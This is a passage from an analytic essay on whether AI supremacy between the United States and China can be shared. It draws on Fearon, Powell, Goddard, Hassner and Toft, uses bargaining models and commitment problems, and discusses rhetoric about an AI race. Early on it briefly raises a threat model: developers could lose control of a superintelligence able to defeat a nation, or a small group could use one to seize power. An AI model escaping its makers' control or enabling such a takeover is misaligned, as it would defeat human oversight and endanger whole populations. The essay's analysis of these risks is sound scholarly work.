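If an American project threatens China's survival, China has good reason to steal its results or attack it. Successful theft would erase the American lead, and if theft failed, China would have more reason to attack, perhaps in a limited way that it hoped wouldn't lead to nuclear war. The United States would be fairly safe from this in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race against. The project might be secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity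 and so many chips. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

If the premises are true, losing control of the system is also more dangerous, because a machine that can defeat a nuclear power can defeat the country that built it. The system would have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. An American project meant to save democracy from a Chinese dictatorship could end with those people ruling the United States as dictators.

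Katzke and Futerman accept that racing could still make sense for a government acting alone. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. They argue that both governments could do better by holding back together.

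They model this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) Each side does best by matching what the other does. With these numbers, a government should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect.

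The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, holding back would make sense only if a government thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

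Whether a government would put the payoff that low depends on how much it wants to win. A government that values mutual restraint at 10, safe and uncontested supremacy at 15 and disaster at 0 will prefer to race alone unless it thinks the chance of disaster is above one in three. Katzke and Futerman's 10 per cent chance of losing control wouldn't be enough on its own, though the risks of war and of a coup at home would add to it. Their argument depends heavily on the premise that governments want survival rather than dominance, which fits badly with an administration that says it wants global dominance. A defender of racing can reject that premise and keep the one about decisive advantage.

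Katzke and Futerman also suggest, too optimistically, that it could be enough for two governments to show each other that they are reliably rational. In their own game, two rational governments that expect each other to race will both race. Each needs some reason to expect restraint from the other, which is why verification matters. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence on widely available hardware.

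The treaty is therefore harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Their case against racing is stronger, because anyone who argues that superintelligence would be decisive has to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would do nothing while it was being built.

### Control and its proceeds

The main objection to this position is that many can share what a superintelligence produces even if only one side can control it. Bostrom would agree with part of this. His singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. He also proposes that whoever develops superintelligence do so for the benefit of all humanity, and argues that the gains would be so large that nearly everyone could be far better off.

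The reply that the leader can stop sharing the proceeds or take them back is more convincing for some proceeds than for others. Nobody can take back the formula for a medicine once other countries know it, and a leader that could make the medicine almost for free would have little reason to try. But the leader could easily cut off a supply of computing power, and a promise not to interfere depends entirely on the leader's intentions. The leader also has good reason to withhold anything that would help the other side catch up, which includes most of what would make the other side secure.

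The objection succeeds if rivals mainly want wealth and health, but mostly fails if they want to be safe from one another. China could become very rich under Aschenbrenner's deal and still be unable to refuse later American demands.

The timing of an agreement also matters. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer once China knows it has lost. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends nearly the opposite, since it lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. A rival that can still refuse could demand something better than a promise, such as its own copy of the system or staff inside the other's data centres. These would give it a way to resist afterwards, but would also reduce the leader's supremacy.

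### What no change of language could alter

If Bostrom and Aschenbrenner are right about the technology, part of the problem doesn't depend on how leaders talk. Two countries can't both be ahead of each other. Leaders' words also don't change whether submarines can be found, or whether AI research keeps accelerating once AI does it or gets held up waiting for chips. A government that calls its lead "stewardship" can disarm its rivals as easily as one that calls it "dominance", so a rival is no safer for accepting the friendlier word.

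Other parts of the argument do depend on what people think and want. Governments decide how much they value supremacy relative to mutual restraint, and that determines whether they face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. They also decide whether to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Nobody can test that belief until someone builds a superintelligence, and a government that is wrong about it could still start a race or a war.

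## The case that rhetoric makes AI supremacy impossible to share

Speeches affect what voters and foreign governments will accept, even though they can't change physical facts such as how hard a submarine is to find. Constructivists, international relations scholars who study how shared ideas shape what states want, think this effect can be enough to make a stake impossible to divide. Such constructed indivisibility comes from how rivals describe and justify their claims, rather than from the physical nature of what they want.

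Ron Hassner and Stacie Goddard, the two political scientists who tried to fill the gap in Fearon's account, wrote about holy places and disputed homelands, so their theories need some adapting to apply to a technology.

### Why holy places resist division

Hassner argued in a 2003 article on sacred space that a place resists division under three conditions: splitting it destroys its value, its boundaries are fixed, and nothing else can replace it. An oilfield meets none of them, because two countries can split the revenue, move the border a few miles or settle for cash. A temple can meet all three if believers think dividing it would destroy its holiness, know where the holy ground begins, and won't accept even a larger temple in another city.

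In *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of a later book, Hassner writes that believers can communicate with the divine at a sacred place, hope for healing or forgiveness there, and learn from its layout and rituals how the universe is ordered. Some places serve these purposes better than others. Jews can pray in any synagogue, but none matters as much to Judaism as the Temple in Jerusalem. Hassner expects believers to be more willing to fight over a place the more it matters to them.

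Outsiders can also defile a holy place, so the community has to decide exactly where the special rules begin, who may enter and how visitors must behave. A rival's presence does harm even if the rival takes nothing, which is a large part of why holy places are so hard to share.

Disputes over land also harden with age, according to Hassner's *The Path to Intractability*. Over time the rivals come to see the territory as a single whole, its borders become clearer, and it gets harder to find a substitute. Hassner doesn't think anyone can predict when a dispute will end, but he thinks it is possible to forecast early how hard it will become to resolve, based on how the rivals first see the territory and what physically limits settlement there.

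Norlen (2003), in *Sacred Stones & Religious Nuts*, studied separatist conflicts in which the rivals had come to see the land as "absolute", so that neither would exchange it for security or money. She found that they could still have to negotiate, because continued violence was worse for them than talking.

### How a claim becomes a trap

Unlike Hassner, who starts from what people believe, Goddard starts from what politicians say in public. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), an article on disputed territory, she argues that land comes to look indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it during negotiations. A legitimation is the public reason someone gives for why a claim is rightful.

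In rough outline, Goddard argues that a politician who wants control of a province needs support, so she looks for a reason that will win votes at home or corner her opponent. Her rivals at home try to outbid her with stronger reasons. Each reason appeals to some people and repels others. If it also appeals to moderates on the other side, it builds ties between the two camps, and each can see that the other has a case. If it repels them, the ties break and the politician is left with only the supporters who already liked the claim. She may then find that compromise would do her too much political damage, a state Goddard calls lock-in. When both sides are locked in, they arrive at the talks with claims that can't both be right.

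Rhetoric can have this effect without anyone intending it. In a summary of her book that Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) reproduced, Goddard writes that most of these politicians are trying to win an immediate argument and don't intend the endless conflict that follows.

In *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009), a chapter of the book, Goddard objects that rational-choice theorists such as Fearon assume indivisibility away by reducing it to something else in the bargaining process, and that scholars who trace it to ethnic or religious attachment make it look inevitable. Politicians use identity for their own purposes, so identity alone can't settle whether people will accept a division.

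### Ireland and Jerusalem

Goddard's Irish case begins when a compromise was still available. Her chapter *Home Rule: A Divisible Ireland* comes before *Ulster Will Fight* (2010), which covers the period when Ireland became indivisible. In the 1880s most Irish nationalists in the British Parliament wanted home rule, under which a parliament in Dublin would run domestic affairs while Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom. Home rule would have shared Ireland by dividing the powers of government instead of the land.

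William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, introduced a bill for Irish home rule in 1886. Lord Randolph Churchill, a Conservative who wanted to bring Gladstone down, wrote privately that "the Orange card" was the one to play, meaning the fears of Protestants in Ulster, the northern province, who didn't want a Catholic majority governing them. He then gave them the slogan "Ulster will fight, and Ulster will be right." The bill failed.

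When the Liberals tried again in 1912, the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, told a rally that he could imagine no length of resistance by Ulster that he would not support. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a covenant against home rule. In July 1914 the parties met at Buckingham Palace to discuss leaving part of Ulster out, but could not agree on which part. Partition followed in 1921, after a rebellion and during a war.

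This sequence fits Goddard's theory well. Churchill chose his claim to beat Gladstone, and it won over Ulster Protestants and many British voters. It offered Irish nationalists nothing they could accept, and later Conservatives couldn't easily drop it. But Ulster Protestants had their own reasons to fear a Dublin parliament, and Churchill may have exploited a deadlock that was coming anyway. By 1914 the two sides were also haggling over counties, which suggests they had begun to accept a division and were stuck on where to put the border.

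Jerusalem, Goddard's other case, was physically divided between Israel and Jordan from 1948 until 1967, when Israel captured the eastern part. In 1980 Israel's parliament passed a law declaring the city, "complete and united", its capital. An Israeli leader who wanted to offer part of the city to the Palestinians then had to explain why he was dividing what his own state had declared whole. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators did discuss dividing it at Camp David in 2000, but the talks failed, partly over Jerusalem.

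Goddard's book *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009) describes Ulster and Jerusalem as "worlds apart" from 1998 onward. In that year's Good Friday Agreement, unionists and nationalists agreed that they would govern Northern Ireland together and that it would stay in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted it to. Neither side had to give up its long-term aim. So the two sides were able to share a territory that people had fought over as indivisible for decades.

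### Objections to the theory

Stuart Elden, a political geographer, reviewed Goddard's book in *Thinking Territory Politically*. He admired the case studies but found the main thesis less important than Goddard thinks, because hardly anyone outside hard-line politics believes that territory is indivisible by nature. He is probably right about that, and Fearon would agree with him. The more contestable part of the theory is its claim that the choice of words caused the deadlock and that other words might have avoided it.

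For that part, Elden's more serious criticism is that Goddard's account of Jerusalem relies mostly on Western and Israeli sources. A theory about how claims repel the other side needs good evidence of how that side heard them. Elden also complains that Goddard hardly discusses whether Jerusalem means the Old City, the suburbs or a much larger area. Negotiators can sometimes use such vagueness, because two governments can each claim "Jerusalem" and mean different places.

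Another objection is that it may not matter where indivisibility comes from. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis quotes the political scientist Monica Toft on this point. Toft argues that unless people can show that socially constructed beliefs are easier to change, there is no practical difference between land that people have made indivisible and something that really is, like the baby in the story of King Solomon. This is a good point, because although people created the belief that Jerusalem is one city, no single prime minister can undo it.

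Sosis is more hopeful. He notes that from 1972 Israeli governments consistently described Gaza as eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred the government of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in the 1990s and removed its settlers in 2005. He thinks that people hold on to an abstract idea of sacred land, which must stay whole, and that this idea may only loosely match the actual territory. Leaders can therefore give up some of the land while their followers keep the idea.

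Gaza also counts against Goddard's argument, because politicians used the kind of rhetoric about it that she says locks them in, and then withdrew. She chose two famous deadlocks and traced them back to rhetoric, but similar rhetoric is probably common in disputes that people settled quietly. Charli Carpenter, who introduced Goddard's summary on Duck of Minerva, adds that attachment to a place seen as indivisible can even keep the peace. The Bosnian city of Tuzla avoided major ethnic clashes in the 1990s because its mayor persuaded people to think of themselves as citizens of one city.

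### The AI race as a dangerous story

The closest thing to Goddard's theory in the AI debate is *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry that the talk itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they look for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. They also acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes, since China had announced national goals and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers.

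Other writers soon adopted the argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a survey of ethical guidelines, argues that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. It also traces the idea of an AI race to the habit of dividing people into insiders and outsiders.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a race to a decisive strategic advantage is untrue in important respects but could come true if enough people act on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a similar passage, in which the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction". The reasoning is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and people promote the strongest versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. On this view,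 the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

This position has become fairly common among critics of the AI race. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* announced a book of essays against the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the phrase "arms race" is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling and narrow the choices politicians consider.

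These writers claim that race talk makes people compete harder and cooperate less. Goddard makes the stronger claim that talk can leave two sides with no division that both would accept. A government could easily cut corners on safety because of race talk and still be willing to sign a treaty. So even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the claim that rhetoric has made AI supremacy impossible to share needs a further argument.

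### AGI as a holy place

One way to make that argument is to treat AGI as something like Hassner's sacred space, though the technology itself fits his conditions poorly. Two countries can run the same AI model without either getting a worse one, and a copy works as well as the original, so a model isn't irreplaceable in the way a relic or a particular hill is. The technology's boundaries aren't fixed either. An article on Lawfare, a law and national security website, objects that the word "race" implies a finish line, while military AI has no fixed end point and knowledge of how to build AI leaks quickly between rivals.

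The case for indivisibility is much stronger for supremacy than for the technology, since half of supremacy isn't supremacy and second place is no substitute. Supremacy resembles sovereignty, which many theorists have considered indivisible by definition. In *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* (2011), Jens Bartelson quotes Hans Morgenthau's view that sovereignty over a territory "cannot reside simultaneously in two different authorities". Yet in practice governments have shared the powers that sovereignty consists of. Members of the European Union set tariffs together, and most still call themselves sovereign.

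A government that says it wants "leadership" in AI, or enough computing power to be secure, can partly succeed, but one that says it wants dominance has ruled out partial success. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan for AI had "Winning the Race" in its title, and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the government as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Such language might make supremacy impossible to share by setting a fixed boundary between winning and losing, which AI itself lacks.

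The other resemblance is the religious tone of some talk about AGI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) compares such talk to prophecies of the end times. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI to cure terrible diseases and bring "maximum human flourishing". The investor Peter Thiel has warned of an antichrist who would use fear of AI and climate change to impose a global tyranny. Lindsay puts the chance that AGI will appear by 2030, or even 2041, at about zero. That is an extreme view, but his comparison doesn't depend on it.

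Some of what Hassner says about holy places fits this talk. People hope for healing and abundance from AGI, and for many of them it gives history a direction. People can also treat secular things as sacred. Sosis defines sacred things as those people set apart and talk about in ways nobody can verify or falsify, and he mentions secular Israeli farmers who felt a mystical bond with their land. He also cites the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's idea that religious claims last longer the less they say about the material world. "Whoever wins AI, wins" would last a long time by that standard, while Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI was plausible by 2027 will soon be tested.

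But talk about AGI lacks the idea of defilement, which in Hassner's account is much of what makes a sacred place hard to share. Nobody thinks an American model becomes worthless because a Chinese engineer uses it. American companies sell access to foreigners, and Chinese companies publish models for anyone to download. The people who talk about AGI as salvation are mostly engineers and investors, while the people who would negotiate over it tend to talk about factories, weapons and jobs. President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over as a hoax. There is little sign that either government considers AGI sacred, though some people in California may.

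### Goddard's steps, applied to AI

Goddard's theory doesn't need anything to be sacred, so it may fit AI better. It begins with people choosing a claim for their own advantage, and there is plenty of evidence of that. Silicon Valley's largest companies promote the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. When Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, supporters of the ban ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued that copyright rules would damage America's prospects in the race.

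Having a motive for a claim doesn't make it false, and some of these people no doubt believe what they say. Goddard's theory applies whether or not they do. The bigger difference is that the politicians she studied were making claims in a dispute that both sides were trying to settle, whereas most of the American speakers wanted to defeat a regulation or win a budget. They weren't bargaining with Beijing and had little reason to consider how it would interpret their words.

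The claim has also been popular with both parties in America. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said at the same hearing that "we want to win against China". President Biden insisted in his January 2025 farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. Whereas the Orange card in Ireland set one British party against the other, both American parties compete to sound tough on China, and neither has much to gain by suggesting that second place would be tolerable.

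Even so, promising to win the race commits politicians to less than it seems. It rules out very few policies, because people use the same claim to support opposite ones. Andreessen used it to argue against regulation, the commission that advises Congress used it to argue for a government project, and Amodei used it to argue for export controls. Lindsay makes a similar point using the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. He thinks some well-known writers imply that AI will bring both order and chaos, which could justify any policy.

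Goddard's theory also predicts that the claim will break ties with moderates on the other side, but the evidence for this is thin. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. This cut a tie, but the reason was security, and a government worried about arrests or espionage would have done the same even if nobody in America had mentioned a race.

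### A right to a place and a prediction about the future

AI differs most from Ireland and Jerusalem at Goddard's last step, where each side becomes unable to see the other's claim as legitimate. The politicians she studied claimed rights that their opponents had to deny. Unionists said that Ulster was British, for example, while nationalists said that Ireland was one nation. The statement that the leader in AI will rule the world is a prediction. It may be wrong, but the Chinese government could agree with it, because it isn't a claim that anyone deserves to rule.

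A winner-take-all claim is most dangerous if both sides believe it. The two sides could deadlock over AI because they agree about what winning is worth, whereas the Irish deadlock came from a disagreement about who was in the right. Explaining the other side's point of view, the usual advice in disputes over rights, might therefore not help at all.

Some American speakers do claim a right to lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei both argue that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system. These two claims are incompatible in just the way Goddard describes. The Chinese Communist Party can't accept that democracies should lead because they are democracies without admitting that it shouldn't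 be in power. This is where her theory fits AI best, and the fit comes more from the democratic justification than from the prediction about who will rule the world.

Trump mostly leaves that justification out. His slogan includes no reason why America ought to win, and he has praised Xi and his commitment to AI. In Goddard's terms, he has given Beijing less to reject than Amodei has, even though he sounds more belligerent.

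Goddard later extended her theory from land to power. Her list of publications (2026) includes an article on how Prussia overturned the European balance of power and another on how Hitler justified his moves between 1935 and 1939. The title of the Prussian article, *When Right Makes Might*, sums up her idea that a rising state meets less resistance if it gives reasons that other states can accept. Winner-take-all claims about AI give rivals no such reason, which makes them poor diplomacy but doesn't by itself rule out every deal.

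### How a prediction could still harden positions

A prediction can still reduce the chance of a deal in three main ways. It can change what governments think a share is worth, make it harder for the leader who makes it to compromise, or convince the rival that the speaker intends to dominate it.

**Beliefs about what a share is worth.** In the earlier example, state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against state B, and both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize than fight. Suppose both governments come to believe that whichever side holds the smaller share will soon lose it to the other. If A gets 0.6, B expects to end up with nothing, so it would rather fight for the 0.3 it expects from war. Only an exactly equal split would last, and A would gain nothing by agreeing to it because it also expects 0.5 from war. Any doubt about whether the shares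 were equal would ruin the deal, and nobody can measure AI that precisely.

The prize and the odds are the same as before, and only the belief about second place has changed. If that belief is true, rhetoric isn't the cause, because the people spreading it are only reporting the facts. Rhetoric is to blame only as far as governments believe more than the evidence supports. Evidence can therefore undo the damage more easily than it could change a belief about God's will, since a government that sees rivals repeatedly catch up with the leader has reason to value second place more.

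**Commitments to an audience at home.** This is Goddard's lock-in, and it can happen whether or not the leader believes the prediction. If a president has told voters for years that second place would be a disaster, his opponents can call any deal that shares the lead a surrender. Suppose signing a partial deal would lose A's leader support worth 0.25 of the prize. He would then need at least 0.75 of the prize to prefer a deal to war, but B won't concede more than 0.7. Any loss above 0.2, the width of the bargaining range, would rule out a deal.

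The penalty has to be larger when war does more damage. If war did 0.3 of damage to each side instead of 0.1, the range would run from 0.3 to 0.9, and the leader's penalty would have to exceed 0.6 to close it. Between two nuclear powers, the penalty would have to be very large, unless it falls on the leader personally while the damage from war falls on the country.

Leaders also have less room to compromise when they have said clearly what counts as losing. Bonar Law could hardly claim that he had always wanted home rule for all of Ireland. A president who says "Whoever wins AI, wins" can still sign an agreement and announce that he has won. Aschenbrenner has committed himself more tightly by calling an early treaty on superintelligence fanciful, but he isn't in government, and officials can ignore him. Politicians who have promised to "beat China" fall somewhere in between, because voters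 may not know or care how a particular inspection clause affects the lead.

A government that hears its rival promise dominance may prepare for the worst, even if the promise was meant for voters. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safe make others feel threatened, and their responses leave everyone less safe. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world might create such a dilemma. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

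Role-playing games offer some suggestive evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act for governments and companies that are developing advanced AI. Running it made the facilitators much more worried about war. They fear that a state that is behind could launch a catastrophic attack when its rival is about to deploy an AI that gives, or is thought to give, a decisive advantage. But these are the facilitators' impressions, and the players weren't risking anything. The players may well have read essays that predict such wars, so the games can't easily show whether governments would think that way without those essays.

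A real government has reasons to discount what it hears. Chinese officials know that American politicians are talking to voters, and Americans know that Beijing is also addressing people at home. Chinese officials can also look at American policy, and the controls on chip exports would worry them however politely Washington explained them. In 2021, before Andreessen or Aschenbrenner had published their essays, China was warning other countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. So the winner-take-all claims since then can't have created China's fear, though they may have confirmed it.

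Promises of dominance would also do much less harm if China could be sure that an American government with a large lead would leave it alone.

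## The case that distrust of future conduct is the real obstacle

Some scholars think the main obstacle to a settlement is that the two governments cannot rely on each other's promises. They believe that if the governments could, neither the nature of AI supremacy nor the way leaders describe it would matter much.

The theory comes from Robert Powell, an American political scientist who used game theory to study war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he argued that indivisibility can't be a separate cause of war, whereas Fearon had doubted only that it was a common one. Powell argued that even when the prize can't be divided, some agreements are better for both sides than fighting, but the two sides have no way to hold each other to one.

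### Drawing lots for a prize nobody can split

In the earlier example, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. If they instead draw lots that give A a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, and they don't have to divide the prize.

Powell argues that any war, however complicated, gives each side some probability of ending up with the prize and destroys something in the process. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so both sides should prefer it as long as they agree on the odds. This is true even of leaders who enjoy a gamble, whom Fearon had left out of his result, because the lottery is just as much of a gamble as the war.

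Whoever loses the draw has a reason to fight, and both sides know this beforehand. If A wins, B has nothing but could still expect 0.3 from starting a war. If B wins, A could expect 0.5 from starting one. Powell compares them to two companies in a contract dispute that would both rather pay for arbitration than for a trial. Arbitration saves them money only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser goes to court anyway.

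Binding the loser to the result would solve this problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation, distinguishes devices that change a party's incentives, such as a fine, from devices that remove an option, as when an army burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. In the example, a fine for ignoring the draw would have to exceed 0.3 for B or 0.5 for A, and no court could make a great power pay it. The prospect of a sufficiently destructive war has the same effect as a fine.

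A peaceful race to superintelligence between Washington and Beijing would be a kind of lottery, since each side has some chance of finishing first. It stays peaceful only if the side that sees itself losing would rather lose than attack.

### Toft's defence of indivisible stakes

In an article also published in 2006, Monica Toft argued that indivisibility can cause war in its own right. She thought scholars had neglected it, and that it helped explain a meaningful share of the violence since the end of the Cold War. She considered it alongside time horizons. People who expect a reward after death, or who think of their nation as eternal, may see years of war as a small sacrifice.

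Toft's main case was Chechnya, which fits the theory she had already set out in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001). She argued there that talks between a state and an ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over its territory and the state regards that territory as indivisible. Chechnya declared independence in 1991, Moscow insisted that it was part of Russia, and Russian troops invaded in December 1994. Earlier that year, Moscow had signed a power-sharing treaty with Tatarstan, another mostly Muslim republic, which settled for less than independence.

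The Chechen wars also give Powell some support. The first ended in 1996 with an agreement to postpone the question of Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. So the two sides did find an outcome between victory and defeat, but it didn't last. In 1999 fighters based in Chechnya raided neighbouring Dagestan, which the Chechen government couldn't prevent, and Moscow sent its army back in. Perhaps Moscow had never intended to give up Chechnya, but either way the two sides had reached a deal without trusting each other.

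A better reason to doubt the lottery argument is that Powell assumes each side values the prize the same way however it wins or loses it. Suppose B would find it shameful to lose its homeland by lottery but not in war, and that the shame is as bad as losing 0.2 of the prize. B has a 60 per cent chance of losing the lottery, so the lottery is now worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 to it. War is worth 0.3, so B will fight even if it fully trusts A to respect the lottery's result.

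That seems realistic for homelands and holy places. Powell doesn't address it, although he grants that states may bargain harder over some issues than others. It is less realistic for AI supremacy, because people have no ancestral or religious ties to it. If a government refused to draw lots for AI supremacy, it would probably be because it didn't trust the winner.

Some statistical evidence also supports Toft. Svensson (2007), in *Fighting with Faith*, examined the pairs of governments and rebel groups in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Pairs in which either side had made explicit religious claims were significantly less likely to end their conflict through a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference. This suggests that what people say they are fighting for matters, though groups that make religious demands may also trust their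 opponents less.

Commitment problems and stakes that people see as indivisible could both be at work. *Mutually Assured Distrust*, an article on ideology in civil wars, raises the possibility that every civil war involves commitment problems but that they do more harm when people see the stake as indivisible. The influence could also run the other way. According to *Territorial Gains and Losses*, a dissertation on territorial disputes, shifts in power lead states to make all-or-nothing demands. A rising state feels entitled to more than it has, while a declining state compares each offer with what it used to have, so both see a compromise as a loss.

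### When one side expects to fall behind

In the lottery, the danger is that the loser will refuse to accept the result. Most people who worry about AI supremacy worry instead about what the winner will do, which is also the subject of most of Powell's article.

Suppose the prize yields 1 in each of five periods, and A and B can divide each period's yield however they like. If they fought now, each would win with probability 0.5, and the winner would keep all five periods' yield. Each side would lose 0.1 once from the war, whoever won. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.4 to each side, while sharing every period equally is worth 2.5.

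But both expect A to become stronger after the first period. Let q be B's chance of winning a war after that. Once A is stronger, it can push B down to what B would get by fighting, which is 4q − 0.1 over the four remaining periods. The most A can offer B now to prevent an attack is the whole of the first period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 4q − 0.1 to B, which reaches the 2.4 B expects from war now only if q is at least 0.375.

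- If q is 0.4, B can have 1 now and 1.5 later, which makes 2.5. A gets nothing now and 2.5 later. Both do better than by fighting, and neither would gain by breaking the deal.
- If q is 0.05, B gets at most 1 now and 0.1 later, which makes 1.1. B attacks at once.

When q is 0.05, the equal split would still be better than war for both of them, but B has no reason to believe A will keep to it. After the first period, A could keep 3.9 of the remaining 4 instead of 2. A might sincerely want to promise not to. In Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to give such a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it will be worthless later.

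The threshold depends on who sets the terms later. If B set them, it could keep up to 4q + 0.1, because A would also rather settle than fight. Powell uses this more generous assumption, which lowers the threshold to 0.325, but B still attacks when q is 0.05.

Powell's own model has no last period. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, B attacks when the loss in its chance of winning is large relative to the damage war would do. A shift of about 11 percentage points is enough when war destroys a tenth of everything, and about 43 points when it destroys 30 per cent. When war destroys half, no shift is large enough, because even a dominant A would rather settle for half than fight for what the war would leave. Nuclear weapons may protect a declining state in this way. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the protection, since A could then win with little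 damage to itself.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that this account explains why B attacks, but not how fighting solves the problem unless one side destroys the other. In the case of AI, B could at least partly solve it by wrecking A's data centres, which would delay the shift in power without conquering anybody. That makes a limited attack more tempting than most preventive wars, although B would have to repeat it whenever A rebuilt.

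This kind of distrust can look just like indivisibility to an outsider. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which is nearly an all-or-nothing demand. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon attributes this demand largely to their belief that no deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He thinks similar doubts about Saddam Hussein worked against a settlement before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

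### Stakes that bring power with them

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. A state that gives up some of it becomes weaker, and its rival can then ask for more. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Fearon showed in a 1996 paper, which Powell discusses, that a sensible state often won't refuse the first concession. If each small concession only slightly raises the rival's chance of winning a war, the weaker state keeps conceding, because no single concession is worth fighting over. Fighting breaks out if one small concession causes a sudden jump in the rival's power, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell recalculated this for a war that destroys a fixed share of the prize. If the share is a tenth, the rival's chance of winning has to jump by at least 11 points or so, which he thought less plausible than the small jumps that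 rivers and ridges cause.

Whoever has more chips and advanced models can build the next generation sooner, so how they are divided now affects who is stronger later. If AI adds to a country's power gradually, a rival that is behind may keep making concessions without ever finding a good moment to fight. If power jumps at a threshold, such as AGI, the rival can't concede the last step before it. People who describe AI as a race with a finish line are claiming that such a jump exists.

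### Leaders who lose office by settling

Powell also applied the theory to domestic politics, where it overlaps with Goddard's idea of lock-in. He imagined a ruling party that gets a larger share of the country's resources in office than out of it.

Suppose again that the prize is worth 1 and, for simplicity, that a party out of office gets none of it. War is worth 0.5 to A, and the best deal B will accept gives A 0.7. A's ruling party has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if it signs a deal and an 80 per cent chance if it goes to war. The deal is then worth at most 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the party, and the war is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The party therefore goes to war, even though the deal would be better for the country as a whole.

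In Powell's terms, this is another promise that nobody can make. If the opposition could guarantee the ruling party a large enough share of the benefits after a compromise, the party would sign. Powell can therefore fit lock-in into his theory, but he takes the party's chances of staying in office as given. Goddard tries to explain why voters would punish the party for compromising.

### What could bind a state that is far ahead

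If distrust is the obstacle, the remedy is a promise that still binds a state once it is strong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make one. Their strategy, which they call restraint, is to convince other governments that the United States would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. A rival that feared such a threat might start a war to prevent it. They claim only that restraint is plausible enough to weigh against other ways of avoiding such a war, not that it is the best one.

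The simplest method is a public promise, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. When q is 0.05, B needs 1.4 from the last four periods to make peace worthwhile, which leaves A with 2.6. A could keep 3.9 by breaking the deal, so the damage to its reputation would have to exceed 1.3, which is more than the whole prize yields in one period.

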